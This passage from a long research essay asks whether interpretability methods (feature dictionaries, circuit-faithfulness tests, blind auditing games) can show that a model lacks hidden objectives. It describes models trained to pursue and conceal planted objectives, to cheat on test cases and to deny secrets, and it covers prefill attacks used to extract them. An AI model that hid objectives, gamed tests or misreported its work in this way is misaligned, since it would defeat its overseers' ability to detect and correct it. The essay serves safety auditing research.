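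SAE supporters can reply that researchers need examples of a concept to build a probe for it, while enumeration is supposed to find concepts nobody has thought of. Templeton and colleagues give a small example. They gave Claude a word and asked it to forget the word. Claude replied that it had, although it cannot do this. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflict was active, which the researchers had not predicted. When they strengthened this feature, Claude's reply revealed the word and acknowledged that it could not forget it. The researchers also tried building probes from the same few examples they had used to pick out features, but they could not interpret the results, and most of the probes failed to change the model's behaviour as intended.

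This is a fair defence of SAEs as a way of generating leads, but enumerative safety also depends on knowing what the dictionary leaves out. An unexpected discovery shows that the dictionary contains something useful, but it is very little evidence about what is missing.

### Labelling millions of features

A dictionary entry is only a list of numbers until someone works out what it represents. If reviewers labeled all 34 million entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary and got 99% of them right, 340,000 labels would still be wrong. At one minute per entry, the work would take one person about 283 years at 2,000 hours a year. Without the dead entries, there would be about 120,000 wrong labels and 100 years of work.

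A large company could afford 100 working years of labor but would struggle to fit them into a pause. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days. Labeling the 12 million live features from one layer of a 2024 model in that time would take about 2,300 people working eight hours every day.

Labelling errors are a bigger problem than the hours required. If 100 of the features were dangerous and each had a 1% chance of getting the wrong label, the chance of mislabelling at least one would be about 63%. And if only 1% of the 120,000 wrong labels were false alarms, inspectors would have to investigate 1,200 harmless features as well as the dangerous ones.

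One option is to automate the labeling. In a typical system, one language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a label. Another model reads only the label and predicts whether the feature will be active on new passages. The accuracy of these predictions determines the label's score. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for this and found that 100 randomly chosen features scored significantly better than 100 neurons.

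Automation deals with the cost, but nobody has shown that it reaches close to 99% accuracy. The average score in Chanin's tests was 0.84, but it cannot be compared directly with 99% because it measures how well the predictions did, not the share of labels that are right. Chanin also could not check the score against known answers, because his artificial features had no meanings for a language model to describe. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs score nearly as well as normal ones.

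A label can also fit a feature's strongest examples but mislead about the rest. The commentary *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives "a false sense of security", because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. For an inspector, the weaker activations might be the important ones. A feature labelled "polite refusals" could have a different role in the model when it is weakly active, and a reviewer who saw only the 20 passages that activate it most strongly would miss this.

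Olah worried about whether people should trust an AI system to do the checking. He compared the problem to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow. He thought there might be ways round it, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. A labelling model trained in much the same way as the model under inspection could have the same flaw. Olah's compromise was to let AI speed up the work while people verify the important parts. People could also check a random sample of the labels. If 300 were all correct, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels were wrong. But hardly any of the 300 would be for dangerous features, whose labels matter most.

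### Dangerous features and dangerous behaviour

Even with a complete and perfectly labelled list of a model's features, there would be no obvious standard for deciding whether the model passes. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, treacherous turns, biding one's time and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling to the public. They did not find this very surprising, since the training data included many stories about betrayal and killer robots. A model also needs to represent deception to recognise a scam or summarise *Othello*. The researchers point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

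A rule against dangerous features would therefore fail every capable model. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a feature that responds to guns. It could belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting dangerous weapons, and we can't tell which from the feature alone. Looking at when a feature is active helps only a little. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, the active features included one for AI escaping human control and threatening humanity, but they note that the model might use such a feature to explain that its training has made it harmless.

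Anthropic's researchers anticipated part of this difficulty in 2022. They suggested that a useful claim would be that features for deception play no part in certain circuits, rather than that the model has no such features. This is a better standard, but to apply it an inspector would need causally faithful accounts of those circuits as well as the list of features.

A model can also behave dangerously without any feature that looks dangerous. Templeton and colleagues note that a model with no feature for New York City could still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A model could represent a harmful plan in the same way. For example, it might sabotage a program using features for "code review", "subtle error" and "nobody has checked this", all of which a good software engineer needs. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a textbook from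 a French AI safety centre, argues that risk often comes more from high-level behaviours than from individual features.

The essay against interpretability quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but might still seize it if the chance came. If the relevant combination of features arises only then, no list made beforehand would contain it. People could in principle work out which combinations are possible, but 12 million features can form about 72 trillion pairs.

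The last of the five premises, that a model without the feature lacks the behaviour, looks the weakest. Better SAEs could improve coverage and better labelling could reduce the errors, but neither would make it safe to infer a model's behaviour from its features.

### What could replace "all"

Nobody knows how many features a model has, so a developer could never prove that it had listed them all. A usable condition would have to be based on something inspectors can measure.

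A standard could apply to concepts of a given frequency. Inspectors could draw up a secret list of 1,000 concepts and require the dictionary to have features for 95% of those that appear at least once in 10 million tokens. Anthropic's tests on cities and foods show that this can be measured. The pass mark would be clear, and a developer could not prepare for the particular concepts. However, the list could include only concepts that people had thought of, and the rarest would be the most expensive to cover. Labeling a billion live features at a minute each would take over 8,000 working years.

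Another standard would measure whether the dictionary captures enough of the model's activations to reproduce a particular behaviour. Researchers could plant backdoors in copies of the model, then run each copy with its activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. If a backdoor stopped working, the dictionary would lack something essential to it. If it still worked, the listed features would be enough to sustain it at that layer, although an inspector might not recognise which ones were responsible. This would test coverage of dangerous behaviour directly, without counting features, but the results might not apply to flaws that arise naturally in training and differ from the planted ones.

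Either standard should include a comparison with partly random SAEs, because if they could also pass, passing would not show that the dictionary had captured much about the model. It should also require a margin larger than the measurement noise. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish them. Orgad and colleagues would also test whether the method leads to better decisions than simpler alternatives such as prompting the model.

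Requiring a complete list of a model's features before training resumes could, with present methods, keep training halted for a very long time. But even an incomplete list could support a veto. If inspectors found a feature for internal conflict that was active whenever the model reported on its own work, they would have a reason to investigate before the run continued.

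## Testing whether an explanation of a circuit is causally faithful

To show that deception plays no part in how a model reports on its own work, a developer would have to identify the circuit that produces those reports and show that nothing outside it affects them. Researchers test such claims by changing a model's activations partway through a computation and seeing how the output changes.

### Patching and ablation

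*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the basic technique, activation patching, with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

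Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see how the model does without it. The simplest way is to set its output to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's usual level of activity. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Averaging removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name comes next, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Another method, resample ablation, replaces the output with its value on one other prompt. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit can still do the task.

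Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, finishes a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the right name, Anna. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads that appears to identify the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and then output the one that is left.

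They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. In the full model, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference that either achieves. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

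- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: for every set *K* of components in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small, so that damage affects the circuit and the model alike.
- Minimality: for every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* such that removing *v* after removing *K* makes a real difference.

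The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for a task. A researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful circuit, but the model can still do the task after that circuit is ablated. GPT-2 does something similar. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the answer to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A developer who removed a circuit for concealing mistakes might likewise find that the model still concealed them.

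The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, achieving 87% of its performance. Every component passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. The circuit also looked complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when an algorithm searched for sets whose removal would produce the largest gap between circuit and model, the gap grew to as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A cruder circuit without the backup heads did about as well on faithfulness, so testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed the omission.

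The explanation did help predict something new. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected repeating both names to cause errors. When both were repeated, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on ordinary sentences. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

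### What an average score hides

Researchers often turn faithfulness into a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 80%. A score of 100% means that the circuit performs as well as the model on this measure, and 0% means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. Scores can also fall outside that range.

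Faithfulness is calculated from the average margin across prompts, so a score of 80% does not mean that the circuit explains 80% of them. Suppose the full model favours its answer by a margin of 4 on every prompt, and the fully ablated model's margin is 0. A circuit reproduces the full model's margin on 95% of prompts but favours the opposite answer, with a margin of −4, on the other 5%. Its average margin is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.6, so its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 90%. A circuit that gave the full model's answer on every prompt, with a margin of 3.6, would also score 90%.

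The problem is worse for rare inputs. If the circuit predicted the reverse on only one prompt in a million, it would score 99.9998%, even if that prompt contained the phrase that triggers a backdoor. The test set would probably not include such a prompt. A circuit can also average 100% while being wrong on individual prompts, if it overshoots on some and undershoots on others. A high average score is therefore evidence about typical inputs, but it cannot support a claim about what the model does on rare dangerous ones.

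In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the faithfulness of the GPT-2 circuit on each prompt. The scores varied very widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

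### Scores that depend on the ablation method

Miller and colleagues also repeated the test that had produced the 87% score, changing one choice at a time. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It fell when they ablated at every token position, or replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of an average. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores were also substantially higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging the logit differences first. They looked at seven earlier studies, and no two had used the same method.

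Some of this reflects real differences in what each ablation tests, rather than measurement error. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The only useful information that one of its connections carries is each character's position in the text. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, which suggests the connection doesn't belong. Which answer is right depends on whether finding the positions counts as part of the task.

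The same choice could matter a great deal in an investigation of deception. If the model deceives on every reference prompt, mean ablation would keep whatever is constant across those prompts, which might include the model's decision to deceive. The resulting circuit could then leave out the components that cause the model to lie and explain only how it words its lies.

### Testing the explanation as well as the location

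Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether researchers have found enough of the right parts, but not whether they are right about what those parts do. For example, a researcher could correctly identify all 26 attention heads in a circuit and still be wrong about the three steps they are thought to carry out.

Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by making every change to the model's activations that the explanation implies should not affect performance. For instance, if a head only records which name occurs twice, its activations on one sentence should be interchangeable with those on any other sentence that repeats the same name. Researchers make all these swaps together and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Miller and colleagues call this rigorous but often impractical, because it treats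 every path from input to output separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives 13<sup>12</sup>, or about 23 trillion, paths through the heads alone.

Causal abstraction starts with a simple program meant to describe what the model does. Researchers change a variable in the program, make the matching change in the model, and compare the outputs. Mueller and colleagues use the example of 17 + 25. A program that adds digit by digit carries a 1 and gets 42. If its carry is replaced with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, it gets 32. The researcher then runs the model on 17 + 25, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, that is evidence for the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model and the program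 give the same output.

For this addition program, the search method that generally did best on the benchmark reached at most 65% accuracy on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 35% on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Either the models do not carry digits this way or the search failed to find where they store the carry, and the test cannot show which. In a multiple-choice science task, by contrast, the same method located the variable for the answer in Llama with up to 99% accuracy.

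High accuracy can also be misleading, because researchers must choose how to translate activations into the program's variables. They usually use only linear translations, which read off directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input.

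Their experiments went further than the theorem. With flexible translations, they matched a program for the two-name task to language models with random weights at 100% accuracy. These models were untrained and could not do the task, so the match cannot have revealed how they did it. With linear translations, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

Growing evidence suggests that models store some information non-linearly, so allowing only linear translations could miss it. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial gains in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Those gains may be real progress in finding variables, or they may partly be the effect Sutter and colleagues describe. Running each method on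 an untrained copy of the same model would help to tell which.

### Interventions that create a mechanism

Makelov and colleagues found that patching can make an unused part of a model look important. Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. Given the input *x*, it computes three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third activation determines the output. The first varies with the input but isn't used, and the second is used but is always zero.

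Running the network on 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the run on 5 into the run on 1 along the diagonal direction between the first two activations, instead of patching the third. The activations become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs on 5. Yet the network never uses the second activation without intervention. The patch switched it on using the difference between the two inputs in the first activation.

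Something similar happened in GPT-2. An automated search found a direction within one layer that seemed to record which name came first. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer strengthened it by 8%. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, patching along the rest cut the preference by only 13.5%. So if suppressing a "deception" direction made a model honest, an inspector would still need to check that the model normally used that direction.

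*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes that these cases are illusions. Wu and colleagues argue that the definition would also count intuitive, desirable explanations as illusions, and that the examples from real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in the three-number network, where rotating the axes makes the suspect direction the faithful one. They also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that kept most of its effect when they removed the inert part. Patching can therefore produce good evidence if researchers run these extra checks.

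### Several explanations that pass the same test

More than one circuit can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to try every possible circuit. It computed exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they could assign logical roles to the neurons in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving over 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

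Language models might have fewer competing explanations, because networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer valid ones, and language models do many things. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger models should have to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

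Accepting an explanation that isn't unique is reasonable if it lets people predict and control the model on every input. XOR has only four input combinations, so every valid explanation of it gives the same answer everywhere. A language model has far more inputs than anyone can test. Two proposed circuits might match it on all 10,000 test prompts but imply different behavior on prompts that give no sign of monitoring. Inspectors who had found only the circuit that implies safe behavior would not know that another circuit fits the tests equally well and implies something different.

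### Circuits in larger models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features predict a layer's output. They substituted these features for the model's neurons and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer on a given prompt. This is how they found the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To test it, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

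The features never predict a layer's output exactly, so each graph also contains error terms that make up the difference but that people can't interpret. If a harmful step ran through these terms, an inspector would see that something unexplained had influenced the answer but not what it was. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to one part of a prompt and not another.

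Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, each graph captured only a fraction of what the model was doing on a single prompt. They also said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person working full time about 18 months, and at the same success rate, about 750 of them would be left without satisfying insight.

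Automated methods are much faster. Mueller and colleagues measured how far the resulting circuits were from perfect faithfulness, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. On the task with the two names, the best methods were off by only 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On hard science questions, the best were off by 0.18. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Given one connection from that circuit and one from outside it, the best method ranked the circuit's connection higher about 81% of the time. That is far better than chance, but would leave many mistakes in a network with thousands of connections.

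A circuit may also explain a model's behavior only on the kind of sentence researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of GPT-2 circuits that keep 5% of the model's connections. One circuit, found using ordinary sentences about two people, scored 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 when they contained filler and −0.62 when they mentioned a third person. It was a poor explanation even on the ordinary sentences, but a developer who reported only that score would have hidden how much worse it did on the others.

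Most of this research also covers much simpler behaviour than a safety decision would concern. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of mechanisms cover only a model's choice of a single next token. A plan to sabotage software could involve thousands of tokens and many separate actions.

### Proofs instead of experiments

The strictest standard would be a mathematical proof about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues explored this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that means about 17 million inputs (64<sup>4</sup>).

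Understanding the model allows a shorter proof. Suppose the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it. A prover can then calculate how strongly the model attends to each number and how reliably it copies, without checking every combination of numbers. The prover has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a mistaken explanation weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. The prover also doesn't have to choose an ablation method, because the proof is about the unaltered model.

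Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, but more faithful explanations made the guarantees stronger. The main obstacle was that each small unexplained part of the model needed a worst-case allowance, and these allowances compounded. The models were one-layer, attention-only transformers, far simpler than any frontier model.

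To justify resuming training, a proof would also have to show that the model never produces a specified harmful output. A guarantee of 95% accuracy over all inputs isn't enough, because the 5% on which the model may fail could include the dangerous ones. Researchers would first have to define the harmful output mathematically, which is easy for an error like picking the wrong number from a list but very hard for deception.

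### What a faithfulness clause would have to fix

Seth and Sankarapu propose giving outside evaluators the access to run activation patching before a model is deployed, although they do not think interpretability is mature enough to verify on its own that a model has no hidden objectives. If a resumption condition relied on such evidence, it would have to settle several choices that researchers now make themselves. A developer could satisfy a clause that merely required "causally faithful explanations of dangerous behaviour" with a high average score on easy prompts.

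The clause would have to define the behaviour narrowly enough to measure, for example as "the model tells its user that a test passed when the test failed" rather than as "deception". The clause would also have to specify where the test prompts come from. An outside auditor could write them in secret, vary their wording and length, and include situations in which the model has something to gain from lying.

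The clause should fix both the pass mark and the ablation method before anyone sees the results. If no method is clearly correct, the clause could name several and count the lowest score. It should also require the same procedure to fail on an untrained copy of the model.

The clause could set a limit for every prompt instead of an average. For example, the circuit might have to reproduce between 80% and 120% of the model's margin on each of 10,000 prompts, and a separate team might then have a month to find a prompt that breaks the limit. This would catch the circuit that reverses its answer on 5% of prompts. It would still not bound the model's behaviour on prompts nobody tried. The developer would need a proof for that.

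Finally, the clause should require the developer to look for other circuits that pass the same tests. If two circuits predict different behaviour, the auditor can run the model to see which is right. If their predictions differ only in a situation the auditor cannot create, such as one the model would classify with certainty as real rather than a test, the developer has not met the condition.

The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names is the most studied circuit in any language model, and it would not meet the limit for individual prompts.

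## Blind auditing games that test for a planted objective

An inspector might detect a hidden objective without being able to explain the circuit behind it. Researchers measure how often inspectors succeed by running blind auditing games like the one Amodei described, in which a red team plants a flaw in a model and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is.

### How Anthropic planted an objective

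*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes the game that most later work builds on. The planted objective concerned reward models. Developers train a reward model to imitate human judgements, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model that learned about those mistakes might start to aim for high scores even at its users' expense.

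The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. In their fiction, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote documents about the mistakes, including company memos, paper abstracts and a food blog. Many of the documents cited a made-up Oxford study. The researchers continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on these documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to hide its reason for doing so.

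This training could have taught the model 47 separate habits rather than an objective. Marks and colleagues count something as an objective only if the model acts on it in a wide range of settings, including ones absent from training. They had therefore left five of the mistakes out of the training. Afterward, the model exploited those five much more often too, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so.

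The researchers also tested mistakes that the model had not read about during training. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour blocks of computer code, and asked about a different article, on solar panels. The model put its answer in a code block. It picked up such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to other groups, such as mathematicians, so suggestibility alone does not explain the result. These effects were much weaker when the researchers left the invented documents out of training. The behaviours were linked only by the claim that reward models favoured them, which is good evidence that the training had planted a general objective.

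### What the four teams did

The game was meant to last about three days. After a day of open-ended investigation, the red team would show the blue teams one odd behaviour (ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself) and ask what caused it. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to known mistakes in reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 mistakes, or at least 47.

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million pretraining sequences, about 450 of which were invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model and read its answers.

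| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Hours until discovery | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Prefilled answers and SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Did not find them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

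On Team 1, one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents in the training data.

Team 2 first listed strange behaviours, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers, and looked for features that were active during them. One of these features led the team to 44 training examples, out of about 70,000, from which the red team had forgotten to remove a hidden scratchpad. The team used the scratchpad's label in a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack revealed more odd behaviours. When the team listed all the behaviours in a prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for mistakes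 in reward models.

Team 3 also used prefill attacks, starting the model's answer with a fake private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for those terms, the team looked up Carlos Mendoza, a name it had noticed in a training example, and found an invented document. The name matched by chance, because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names. Marks and colleagues think this made little difference, since the team was about to run the searches that would have succeeded anyway.

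Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. The team did notice that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.

### What the data contributed and what interpretability contributed

Team 3 had the weights but in practice used only prompts and answers, as Team 4 did. The main difference was that Team 3 also had the training data. It found the planted objective in a seventh of the time that Team 4 spent searching without success. The teams also differed in size and background, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), calls data access crucial.

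Team 4 could have won without the training data, because the model would describe the mistakes in detail if asked about the Oxford study. But the team had too many possible explanations to choose between. For example, it could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk directly, whereas the other teams could see that most of the training data looked like normal chat.

The case for interpretability rests mainly on Team 1's speed, and Marks and colleagues weakened it themselves by using Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a small, separate model and did not use the model under audit, so it cannot have extracted anything hidden in that model. Team 1's SAE may have worked in much the same way, by matching one piece of text about misbehaving AI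 with another. The team could also interpret the SAE's features only by looking up the training examples that activated them.

SAEs did better when the researchers started from the behaviour. Semantic search for a recipe with unwanted chocolate only returns more recipes, but the SAE features active on that recipe include one for mistakes in reward models. Across 100 ordinary chats, two features of this kind were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the model's turn. This is better evidence that the model represented its objective internally, although the researchers found it after the game, when they already knew the objective.

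The evidence that these features cause the behaviour is less clear than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports there that switching the features on and off proved them responsible for the chocolate. According to the paper, however, strengthening them sometimes made the expected behaviour less likely, and the researchers could pick them out reliably only by making large changes and ignoring whether the effect was positive or negative. An explanation that gets the direction of an effect wrong would fail most faithfulness tests for circuits.

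Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can in principle be valuable in an audit, but that they would need more blind games to know whether it is in practice. A developer who cites a win like Team 1's as evidence for interpretability should therefore have to show that searching the training data would not have worked as well.

### The same objective in an open model

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They hid it better than in the original model, which had revealed it in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's side of a conversation and in 11.4% when asked to complete a passage about the assistant's strange behaviour. On the new model, both rates were close to zero.

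The researchers then tried an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on ordinary Llama, so it had never processed the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's turns, they found one that also responded wherever the model exploited a mistake, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film. The same feature responded to the invented documents.

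This partly addresses the concern that Team 1's SAE worked only because its training data contained the answer. But in ordinary Llama the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning would probably have dismissed it. The researchers did not run an auditing game on this model, so there is no success rate, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a blue team.

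### Auditors that can play again

People cannot replay a blind game once they know the answer. Anthropic had planned only one team with SAEs, but on the first day an auditor in New York solved the game before most of its members in California were awake. The organisers had to separate this auditor and anyone who had seen the solution from the rest of the team. A fair comparison of two tools would need a fresh set of experts for each, and there are not many such experts.

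An automated auditor is a language model with tools for investigating another model. Researchers can start it from the same state hundreds of times, with and without a given tool, and compare the success rates.

In July 2025, Anthropic tested an automated investigator on the March game. With chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, it won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so its win rate may be lower on a new game.

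The company built two other agents. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had described, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and elicited 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to find them.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

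Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used automated auditors on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of these are closer to habits than to objectives. They made four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two planting methods and two levels of concealment training. They planted the behaviour using documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then gave the model weaker or stronger training to conceal it.

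Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. One set included transcripts from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test how a model behaves in a wide range of scenarios.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
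| Completing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Without the helper model to write varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the auditor used them badly or not at all. SAEs helped little overall. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

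SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of any proposal to regulate AI. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with helper-written prefills and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

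Some failures came from the auditor rather than the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases. The SAE found features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may narrow this gap, so these results could understate what the tools can do.

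How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that built its own test models could more than double its score by planting the flaws in a way that made them easier to find.

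### Secrets a model uses but does not state

One reason white-box tools fail is that the relevant information may not be in the activations when the inspector looks. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to act on a secret while denying it. Some gave hints about a secret word, some answered as if they knew the user's gender, and one followed an instruction written in code. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

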